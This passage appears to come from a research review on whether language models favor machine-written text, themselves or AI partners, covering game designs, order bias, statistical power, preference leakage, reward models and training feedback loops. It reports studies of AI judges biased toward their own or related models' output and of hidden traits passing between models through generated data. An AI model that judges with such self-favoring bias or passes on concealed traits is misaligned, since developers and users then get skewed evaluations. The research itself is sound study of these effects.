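The best test of loyalty is a one-way allocation game, in which the agent divides points among itself, a person and an AI. The recipients make no move, so their skill and habits don't matter. The agent must also know that it will never receive anything from them or their group, whereas Wang and colleagues' agents had reason to expect points from others. Telling the agent that each recipient acts for a human client would also remove any reason to favor the person because only a person can spend the points.

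The guessing game is a good test of beliefs about rationality, provided it has at least three players, so that zero isn't always a safe guess. Winning depends on forecasting the other players' numbers, and a guess doesn't give the other players anything. The experimenter can also ask for a forecast of the average and reward accuracy, although Kumar and colleagues' results show that an agent's behavior can be inconsistent with its stated forecast.

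To test the convention explanation, agents should play a coordination game without knowing who their partners are. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) adds a useful baseline. The researchers asked 16 models and 301 people twelve open questions, such as "name any city in the world". Some only had to answer, some had to match a partner's answer, and some had to give a different one. The researchers then calculated how often two answers matched.

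| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Give the same answer | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Give a different answer | 4% | 27% | 9% |

When the instruction is to give any answer, there is no partner to think about, so the matches measure habit alone. Trying to match adds 17 points for people and 14 for copies. Copies therefore match more often than people because they share habits, not because they reason better about their partner.

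The last row is the most useful for telling conventions from loyalty. An agent loyal to its copy would have no reason to name the same city when matching makes both lose. A shortage of possible answers doesn't explain the failures, because two copies matched only 12% of the time when models listed up to 100 valid answers and picked one at random.

### Stated and actual counterparts

An experimenter can vary what an agent is told about its partner separately from who the partner really is. Some agents told to expect a copy of themselves would play a copy and others would play a person, and agents told to expect a person would be split the same way. Favoritism that comes from loyalty or from beliefs about the partner should depend on what the agent was told, while favoritism that comes from shared conventions should depend on the real partner.

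In one-shot games this crossing takes almost no extra work, because no player sees the other's move. The experimenter can collect everyone's answers once and pair them in any combination afterward. Ballestero and colleagues compared copies with different models this way.

They also varied the description of the partner. The main experiment told the models that their partner was "another LLM" (a large language model), while two other versions described it as an identical copy or another person. The copy description raised matching by 1.7 points when matching was rewarded and lowered it by 2.0 points when differing was rewarded. The "person" description raised it by 0.9 and 1.2 points, respectively. None of these average changes was statistically significant. Replacing the real copy with a different model, however, cut matching from 72% to 53%.

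The real partner thus mattered far more than the stated one, but the test of the descriptions could miss some of their effect because it counted only matches between copies. If the word "person" made every copy switch from Tokyo to Paris, two copies would still match as often as before. Pairing the models' answers with those of real people would reveal such a switch. One may well occur, since in Aharon and colleagues' study a model matched people better when the prompt described a human partner from the same city.

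Results also differed between models, which the average doesn't show. Models that don't reason at length before answering were significantly better at giving different answers once they knew they faced a copy.

### Predictions and tests

The tables list each explanation's predictions. T marks a predicted change that at least one experiment has tested, and P marks one that experiments have tested only in part, for example without any human text. A predicted change without a mark is untested. Cells that predict no change are never marked, because any experiment that tests the rest of the row also tests them.

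For text, the entries describe a judge's preference for machine writing.

| Change | Better text | Predictable wording | Self-recognition | Loyalty to machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare texts of equal quality | Disappears (P) | Remains (P) | Remains for own text (T) | Remains if the judge can spot machine text |
| Give both texts one style | Remains if the content is better (P) | Disappears (P) | Shrinks for own text (T) | Shrinks if style gave the machine away |
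| Make the wording less predictable, same content | No change | Shrinks (P) | Shrinks for own text (P) | No change |
| Label the text "AI" | No change | No change | No change | Grows (T) |
| Label the text "your own" | No change | No change | Grows (T) | No change |
| Use an unrelated model as judge | No change | Little change | Moves to the new judge's text (T) | No change |

For games, the entries describe the agent's play.

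| Change | Loyalty to machines | Beliefs about rationality | Shared conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way allocation: label a recipient AI instead of human | Gives more (P) | No change | No change |
| Guessing game: label the opponents AI instead of human | No change | Guesses lower (T) | No change |
| Matching game: replace a different model with a copy, same description | No change | No change | Succeeds more often (T) |
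| Differing game: replace a different model with a copy, same description | No change | No change | Fails more often (T) |
| Any game: give a false label | Follows the label (P) | Follows the label (P) | Follows the real player (P) |

Giving both texts the same style is a common experiment, but it doesn't separate the explanations well, because three of the four predict that the preference will shrink. Making a judge's own text less predictable has a similar weakness, because it also makes the text harder to recognize. Changing the judge's activations could in principle change its belief about who wrote a text without changing the text itself.

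Comparing texts of equal quality separates the quality explanation from the others. Roytburg and colleagues use the most careful version of this comparison, a control that replaces the judge's own answer with an inferior answer from another model. This control can make an apparent self-preference disappear. In a reading test, Qwen2.5 7B voted for its own wrong answers 30% of the time, but it voted for other models' wrong answers 6.5 percentage points more often.

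### The order of the options

Even a well-crossed design can give misleading results if the judge chooses by position. Żatuchin had position records for 27 runs from the data of Laurito and colleagues. In each run, one judge compared one model's texts with the human ones. The share of choices that went to the first-listed text ranged from 11% (GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4's film summaries) to 92% (Llama 3.1 70B judging Mixtral's product descriptions). In the median run, 40% of items counted as decided by order, meaning that the judge picked the same position again after the texts were swapped.

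A judge's tendency to pick the first or second option varies between tasks and even between runs. In the 2024 preprint by Laurito and colleagues, Llama 3 8B picked the first option in 63% of product choices and 17% of choices between papers. GPT-3.5, run twice on the same film summaries on the same day, picked it 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other.

Even when judges see every pair in both orders, the habit of choosing by order can pull some shares more strongly toward 50% than others. Llama 3.1 70B let order decide 72% of the comparisons that involved its own product descriptions and only 26% of those that involved other models'. In the raw shares, it seemed to mark down its own descriptions by 19.5 points, but among the items it decided by content, it favored them by 1.9 points. Mixtral's apparent preference for its own descriptions fell from 12.1 points to 0.2 when only the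 items it decided by content were counted. Both apparent biases in the raw shares were products of order.

Even after leaving out items where the order of the texts decided the judge's choice, the measured preference can be stronger than the judge's overall preference, because the remaining items may be those where the texts differ most. Żatuchin recommends recording each text's position in every trial and including it in the statistical model. In games, open questions avoid the problem because they give the model no list of options whose order could affect its choice.

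### The wording of the prompt

Laurito and colleagues used a single prompt for each type of choice and suggest that later work vary it. They did vary the instructions to the writing models. One version supplied the product's title and asked for an attractive description, and the other did neither. As a judge, Mixtral 8x22B chose GPT-3.5's descriptions 79% of the time under the first version and 69% under the second, but it chose GPT-4's almost equally often under both (95% and 96%). A preference for machine text can thus depend on whether the writing model was asked to make the product attractive.

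How a label reaches the judge can matter as much as the label itself. Popov had Claude Sonnet 5.5 score the same exam answer under two file names, one neutral and one naming Claude as the source, and delivered the answer in three ways.

| Delivery | Neutral name | Claude named | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| File name and text in the prompt, through an outside service | 3.56 | 4.25 | +0.69 |
| The same text in the prompt, through another Claude model | 5.57 | 5.58 | +0.01 |
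| Uploaded file, through another Claude model | 4.77 | 4.49 | −0.28 |

The table shows that a single setup can produce self-preference, neutrality or the opposite of self-preference, depending on how the label is delivered. It covers only one document and one judge, so it can't show which delivery is typical. Long and Teplica's results also shrank when they reworded their prompts. Experiments should therefore use several phrasings and at least two ways of delivering the label, because a result that holds under only one phrasing or delivery is weak evidence about the model.

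### More models or more trials

By a standard calculation, an experimenter would need nearly 10,000 independent choices for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the invented residue of 0.02, the difference between 0.50 and 0.52. About 110 for each version would give the same chance of detecting the style effect of 0.18.

Trials are only part of the problem, because each pairing of a writer and a judge also has quirks that repetition doesn't remove. Żatuchin gives this formula for the standard error of the own-model premium:

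standard error = √((*s*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / (*k* − 1))

Here *k* is the number of models that both write and judge, *n* is the number of valid choices for each pairing, *p* is the typical share and *s* is the noise between pairings. Adding models shrinks every term, but adding trials shrinks only the term with *n*. If *s* is 0.037, as he estimates, five models leave a standard error of at least 0.0185 even with unlimited trials.

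The table shows the chance of detecting a five-point premium. Each total is the number of pairings multiplied by the number of choices per pairing.

| Models | Choices per pairing | Total choices | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 5,000 | 66% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 81% |
| 5 | 3,000 | 75,000 | 85% |
| 8 | 200 | 12,800 | 86% |
| 10 | 200 | 20,000 | 92% |

An experiment with eight models and 12,800 choices does slightly better than one with five models and 75,000 choices. Żatuchin also advises including several models from each developer, to distinguish a model's preference for its own text from a preference for text by related models.

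The same logic applies to the texts. In his first experiment, Popov had each judge score four documents 152 times under every label. Claude scored documents 0.10 points lower on average when they carried its own name than when they carried a rival's, with a narrow interval from −0.14 to −0.06. But the difference was −0.56 for a book excerpt and +0.75 for the exam answer. One more document like the exam answer would have made the average positive. The narrow interval applies only to those four documents and is almost no help in predicting the difference for another.

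His second experiment used 90 texts and scored each only 12 times under each label. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, a little over 60% of the variation due to labels came from an effect that was constant across documents. For Claude the share was about 18%, and the rest depended on which document carried the label. An experimenter with a fixed budget should therefore add texts before adding repetitions.

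### Models that suspect a test

A model may also recognize that it is in an experiment and respond to that. The guessing game and the dictator game appear in many textbooks, so an agent might produce the result it associates with the study. A judge that sees conspicuous labels might try to please the tester.

Haverals and Martin had different people judge each set of styles under each labeling, so that nobody would notice the labels changing. This is unnecessary with models if every trial is a new conversation, because nothing carries over from the previous one. A single prompt can still look like a test, though. Placing the label where it would ordinarily occur, as Popov did with file names, makes this less likely, as does inventing a game with unfamiliar rules but the same payoffs.

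When labeling a counterpart as human or AI doesn't change a model's behavior, it's hard to tell whether the model doesn't care who its counterpart is or doesn't believe the label. Disbelief can also create a difference in behavior, as it seems to have done when Wang and colleagues' agents doubted that the humans were real.

One check is to read what the models write before they choose. Ballestero and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify each model's reasoning by whom the model seemed to think it was playing. Most of the reasoning either matched the description of the partner or didn't mention the partner. Researchers could use the same method to find trials in which a model writes that it is being tested, and compare its choices there with those in the other trials. The absence of such a remark would be weak evidence that the model didn't suspect a test, since judges rarely mention the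 labels that sway them.

The human baseline has a related problem, because people recruited online may ask a chatbot for the answer. Ballestero and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, recorded when participants switched browser tabs, and hid instructions in the page to catch anyone using a model. If many participants had used one anyway, their answers would have looked more like the models', and the measured gap between people and machines would have been too small.

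## How training on AI output could strengthen the preference

The experiments so far test models after training. Developers increasingly train new models on the output of existing ones, so a model that favors machine text could pass on that preference by choosing which answers a new model learns from or by writing the answers itself.

### How AI feedback works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how developers use an AI judge in place of human labelers. The judge gets much the same instructions a person would. One well-known prompt includes instructions to be impartial and to ignore the order and length of the answers. The judge's choices then shape a new model in four steps.

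1. The model in training writes several answers to each request.
2. The judge compares the answers in pairs and picks a winner each time.
3. The developer trains a reward model to give higher scores to the winners.
4. The model in training writes more answers, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty limits how far the model can drift from its earlier behavior.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the new model directly from the judged pairs.

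In step 3, the difference between two scores usually sets the odds of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a judge picks machine style in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, the reward model learns to score machine style about 0.41 higher, because ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. In the standard solution for step 4, training multiplies the model's odds of using machine style by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. A model that used machine style half the time before training would then use it 60% of the time if β is 1, and 98% of the time if β is 0.1. With a weak penalty, one round of training can turn a judge's mild preference into a nearly uniform style, provided nothing else in the score counts against that style.

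Comparing answers in pairs may strengthen the preference further. On instructions that can be objectively checked, Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they scored a single answer or graded it with a checklist.

### An example over three rounds

Suppose half of a model's answers are in machine style and half in human style, and a judge compares them in random pairs. In mixed pairs, the judge picks the machine style 60% of the time. In the other pairs, both answers have the same style, so the choice makes no difference. After the first round, the share of machine style among the winners is

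0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55

The next model learns from the winners and reproduces their mix, so the second round starts at 55%.

| Round | Both machine style | Mixed | Both human style | Machine style among winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 55% |
| 2 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 65% |

If *s* is the current share and *p* is how often the judge picks machine style in mixed pairs, each round adds *s*(1 − *s*)(2*p* − 1) to the share. After ten rounds the share would be 89%.

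The rise depends on the two styles being equally good and on nobody correcting the judge. If people decided half of the mixed pairs and picked human style 60% of the time, the two preferences would cancel and the share would stay at 50%. It would also stay there if human-style answers were better often enough for the judge to pick them in half of the mixed pairs. The example assumes that developers add no new human text and that each model copies the winners' mix exactly.

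The judge's preference stays at 60% throughout, so only the writing changes. The preference would grow only if the new model, used as a judge, picked machine style more than 60% of the time. That is plausible, since judges seem to like wording they find predictable, but it needs separate evidence.

### Training on text that models wrote

A model can also pass on its style without judging anything. Developers can have a strong model answer thousands of requests and then train a new model to reproduce the answers. Developers also train new models on web pages collected in bulk, including some that models wrote.

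*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares the style of model-written texts with that of human originals. An old OpenAI model, davinci-002, which the study describes as the last model not trained on earlier models' text, matched the originals very well. The base version of Llama 3.1, which was trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, did best overall. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5 matched some kinds of text far worse than others. Machine style therefore seems to come mainly from the later stages of training and less from machine text on the web. However, Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the web has probably gained machine text since then.

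### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges favor models trained on the judges' own answers. Three judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered 30,000 requests. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. Two models trained on different judges' answers then responded to the same test questions, and both of those judges evaluated the responses.

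Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and its win rate with GPT-4o, its own teacher, as judge is 10 points higher, which is 20% of that average. The leakage score is the average of this percentage across the two students.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
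| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o and Llama could both be biased even if the leakage score is near zero. The score registers only differences between the two teachers, so it stays low if both favor the same machine style. It therefore can't measure a preference that all models share, and this shared preference made up by far the larger part of the overall preference in the shopping data.

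Li and colleagues varied the link between teacher, student and judge, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| What connects the judge to the student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| The judge's student wrote them, for the same requests | 19.3% |
| The judge's student wrote them, for new requests | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's series wrote them | 8.9% |
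| A model from a different series in the judge's family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge chose between answers (DPO) | 5.2% |
| The judge's answers appeared as examples in the prompt, without training | −2.7% |

In the second and third rows, a student trained on the judge's answers wrote new answers, a second student learned from those, and the judge's influence was almost undiminished. The DPO row is the closest to AI feedback, and its leakage was less than a quarter of the leakage from written answers. This makes sense because a full answer contains hundreds of style choices to copy, while a verdict only indicates which of two answers is better. The answers in the DPO test came from an existing dataset of responses by various models, so the test didn't measure what happens when judges compare human with machine writing.

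When the researchers mixed the teacher's answers with human-written ones, leakage rose with the teacher's share of the mix, and there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared. Leakage was weakest on mathematics and stronger on subjective questions, such as ones about writing.

The judges' preference for their own students doesn't seem to come from recognizing the students' answers. When asked whether their own student had written an answer, the judges did about as well as random guessing. But a small classifier trained to tell three students' answers apart identified the right student 82.4% of the time, so the students had evidently acquired distinctive patterns from their teachers. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT-4o and Gemini leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. Replacing words reduced it less.

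Leakage can also influence which models developers consider successful. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, which ranks models using a GPT-4 judge, with a ranking based on human votes. Three versions of Vicuna, a model trained on ChatGPT conversations, ranked on average 1.33 places higher under the GPT-4 judge than under human votes, and the judge model itself ranked one place higher. Both differences are small and based on very few models.

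The researchers found that a student inherits its teacher's style and benefits when the teacher judges it. They never used the students as judges, so their results don't show whether a student also inherits its teacher's preferences.

### Reward models that favor machine style

If AI feedback strengthens machine style, reward models should score machine text higher than people do. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,133 story prompts, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones. The best existing model, GPT-4o acting as a judge, picked the preferred story 66.3% of the time, and several specialized reward models did worse than the 25% expected from chance. The models did much worse when the preferred story was by a person and the rejected ones were by language models.

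One weakness of that comparison is that for most of the machine-written stories, four language models proposed the winner and people then checked it. Model judges may be more likely to agree with winners that other models proposed, which would widen the gap between the two groups.

Xia and colleagues then trained two reward models on about 100,000 pairs, many of them based on human stories and readers' reactions. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 75.0% for the version built on Qwen3 8B, and the new models also did better on human stories. In about 30,000 of the pairs, the preferred story was written by a human and the rejected one was a model's rewrite, so some of the gain may come from the models simply learning to favor human text. Even so, the result shows that developers can change a reward model's preferences by changing its training data.

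The preference for a particular model's style is much smaller. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured it by how much more predictable an answer was to a given model than to a panel of other models. This difference in predictability explained about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4% to 16% for individual models. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu models ranked answers from models in their own lineage slightly higher than other reward models did.

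Some researchers use reward scores to detect machine text. *ReMoDetect* (2024) found that reward models score text from models trained on human preferences higher than human-written text. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) computes a score from the versions of a model before and after instruction training, and treats a high score as a sign of machine authorship. Training pushes models toward whatever earns a high reward, so their text would score well even if the reward had originally reflected only human preferences. These results therefore don't show that reward models favored machine text from the start.

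### Judges before and after preference training

*Beyond the Surface* compared base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training is the later stage of training that uses instructions and often preference data. Base models already favored their own answers more than neutral judges did, and post-training did not consistently increase this bias. In one comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a bias of 25.6 points and the post-trained version had a bias of 0.2 points.

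This seems to count against the idea that preference training creates the bias. But base models are unreliable judges because they haven't been trained to follow judging instructions. The researchers had to put two examples in the prompt to get verdicts from them. In a separate experiment, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) found that a base model with 12 billion parameters couldn't score text against criteria at all. Post-training makes a model a competent judge and may also change its preferences, so comparing models before and after it can't separate the two effects.

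*Beyond the Surface* also compared three models built on the same Qwen base but trained differently afterward. Qwen2.5 32B favored its own answers by 2.6 points, a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by 4.8 points, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Qwen's own developers, by 0.6 points. The model trained on another model's text had the largest self-preference, but the differences are small and each figure comes from a single pairing with Llama 3.1 70B.

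All of this concerns a judge's preference for its own answers. To test the feedback loop, researchers would have to measure the preference for machine text over human text at each stage. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a suitable design to study a different bias, the tendency to agree with the user. It sorts requests by whether the reward model favors agreement, then checks whether training on that reward moves the model in the predicted direction. Researchers could do the same with requests where the reward model favors machine style.

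### Hidden traits in generated text

Some traits may pass between models without any visible sign in the text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and to continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes came to share the obsession, which Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning.

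Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether a teacher model can pass a preference to a student model through ordinary prose. A teacher with a preference for a particular animal paraphrased texts without changing their meaning. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the texts expressed dislike of it. Checking the content of synthetic data for bias would therefore miss some of the biases the data transmits.

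A preference for machine text could in principle spread the same way, but these experiments transmitted a love of animals, which prompts had given the teacher models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* also argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a training method that uses less compute because it adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect may not appear when developers train all of a model's weights.

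### Successive rounds and fresh human text

No study appears to have followed the preference for machine text through successive rounds of training. Li and colleagues' two-step chain comes closest, but no judge selected answers between the steps. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) tracked how much models overrated their own output as they repeatedly revised it, but did not retrain them. It also had models score up to 32 of their own candidate answers and keep the best, as some training methods do. Overrating grew with the number of candidates, but this would happen even with an unbiased judge whose scores contain random errors, because the top-scoring candidate is likely to be one the judge overrated by chance.

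Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, mathematically analyzed two models trained in repeated rounds on a mixture of real data, their own and each other's output, and outputs that users picked as the best. If real data make up a large enough share of each round, the models settle at a single stable point. The proof assumes a simpler training objective than real language models have, although the paper's experiments gave similar results without that assumption.

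Machine style can still be common at a stable point. In the three-round example, suppose human-style text written by people makes up a fixed share of each new training set.

| Judge's rate of picking machine style | Fresh human text | Machine style in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 74% |
| 60% | 10% | 44% |
| 60% | 17% or more | 0% |
| 89% | 10% | 86% |

The last row uses the rate at which models chose GPT-4's product descriptions. A small amount of human text can hold back a mild preference, but it takes much more to hold back a strong one.

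Having people pick the best outputs is less dependable when two models learn from each other's output as well as their own. Zhang and colleagues found that more human selection for one model can make either model less aligned with its users. Each model also learns from output that the other model's users preferred, and the two groups of users may want different things. Earlier work had shown that human selection always improves a single model that learns from its own output.

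Human feedback may not correct the preference either, because people reward some of the same features. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a study in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human raters as well as language models. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that people don't always prefer human-written text, particularly when they can't tell who wrote it. However, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares human and model choices between answers that differ in one feature, such as length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and describes systematic cases where preference models value such features more than people do.

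Developers can also correct the judge. Li and colleagues tested remedies on GPT-4's comparisons between its students and other models. Without a remedy, GPT-4's rate of wrongly favoring a student was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly favoring a rival. Adjusting the scores using a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points. Reasoning before the verdict reduced it only to 15.6, and a warning in the prompt did not help.

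Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five model families by majority vote. This reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and accuracy did not fall. Voting works because judges differ in how they treat their own family's text. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, a Gemma judge favored its own family by 3.8 points and a Llama judge by 2.6, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harder on its own. A vote would not remove a preference that all the judges share. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found such a preference in judges of different sizes, which preferred machine summaries, even those written by a smaller model, to human ones.

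### Older and newer models

If training on AI output strengthened the preference, newer models might show more of it. Most comparisons across generations are rough, because newer models also differ in size and ability, and studies use different tests. The table lists results that allow some comparison, mostly from experiments described earlier. The figures in the first three rows show how much more often models chose the machine text than people did, in percentage points.

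| Tendency | Earlier model | Later model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' excess over people, products | GPT-3.5's text: 37 | GPT-4's text: 53 | Grew |
| Models' excess over people, papers | GPT-3.5's text: 11 | GPT-4's text: 17 | Grew |
| Models' excess over people, films | GPT-3.5's text: −1 | GPT-4's text: 12 | Grew |
| OpenAI judge's bias toward its own or its family's text | GPT-4: +52 points | GPT-6.1 Sol: +0.34 on a 10-point scale | Still positive |
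| Claude judge's bias toward its own or its family's text | Sonnet 4.5: −23 points | Sonnet 5.5: −0.28 on a 10-point scale | Still negative |
| Median guess against AIs compared with people | GPT-3.5: no difference | GPT-5: 22 lower | Appeared |
| Favoring an arbitrary group, when giving is free | GPT-4o mini: 2.7; GPT-5.6 Terra: 9.6 | GPT-6 Astra: 0.0 | Grew, then vanished |

The first three rows, from Laurito and colleagues, are the cleanest comparison because the same judges considered the same items and only the writer changed. They show that newer machine text can appeal more strongly to models than to people, but not that newer judges prefer it more strongly than older ones do. They also cover only two writer models, both from one company.

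The rows on self-preference use different measures, so only the direction is comparable. OpenAI's judges favored their own text in both generations, while Popov's result for Claude Sonnet 5.5 fits the earlier finding that Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down. A training loop that only strengthened each model's preference for its own text would not easily produce Claude's pattern.

The task can also reverse the preference. Pombal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 excused failures in its own code 1.78 times as often as failures in unrelated models' code, but the ratio was 0.93 for health advice. In *UDA* (2025), several models judged the same answers, and their biases toward their own answers ranged from −38% to +90%. Given this range, replacing one judge with another from the same year could change the result more than moving to a newer generation.

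Larger models have less self-preference by one measure and more by another. In *Beyond the Surface*, the smallest Qwen2.5 model differed from neutral judges by 41.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter version differed by 2.1. But the harmful self-preference that Chen and colleagues measured, which counts only cases where the judge's own answer is wrong, increased with ability. On multiple-choice questions about facts, Roytburg and colleagues found that 7 of 11 models still significantly favored their own answers after controlling for uncertainty. They suspect that post-training makes models prefer particular ways of arguing, but they did not test this.

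In *Blind to the Human Touch*, smaller models tended to pick the first summary and larger ones the last, but both still preferred machine summaries. Researchers would get a better comparison from the shopping test if they repeated it with the same descriptions, a new human panel, and judges from several generations of one model family.
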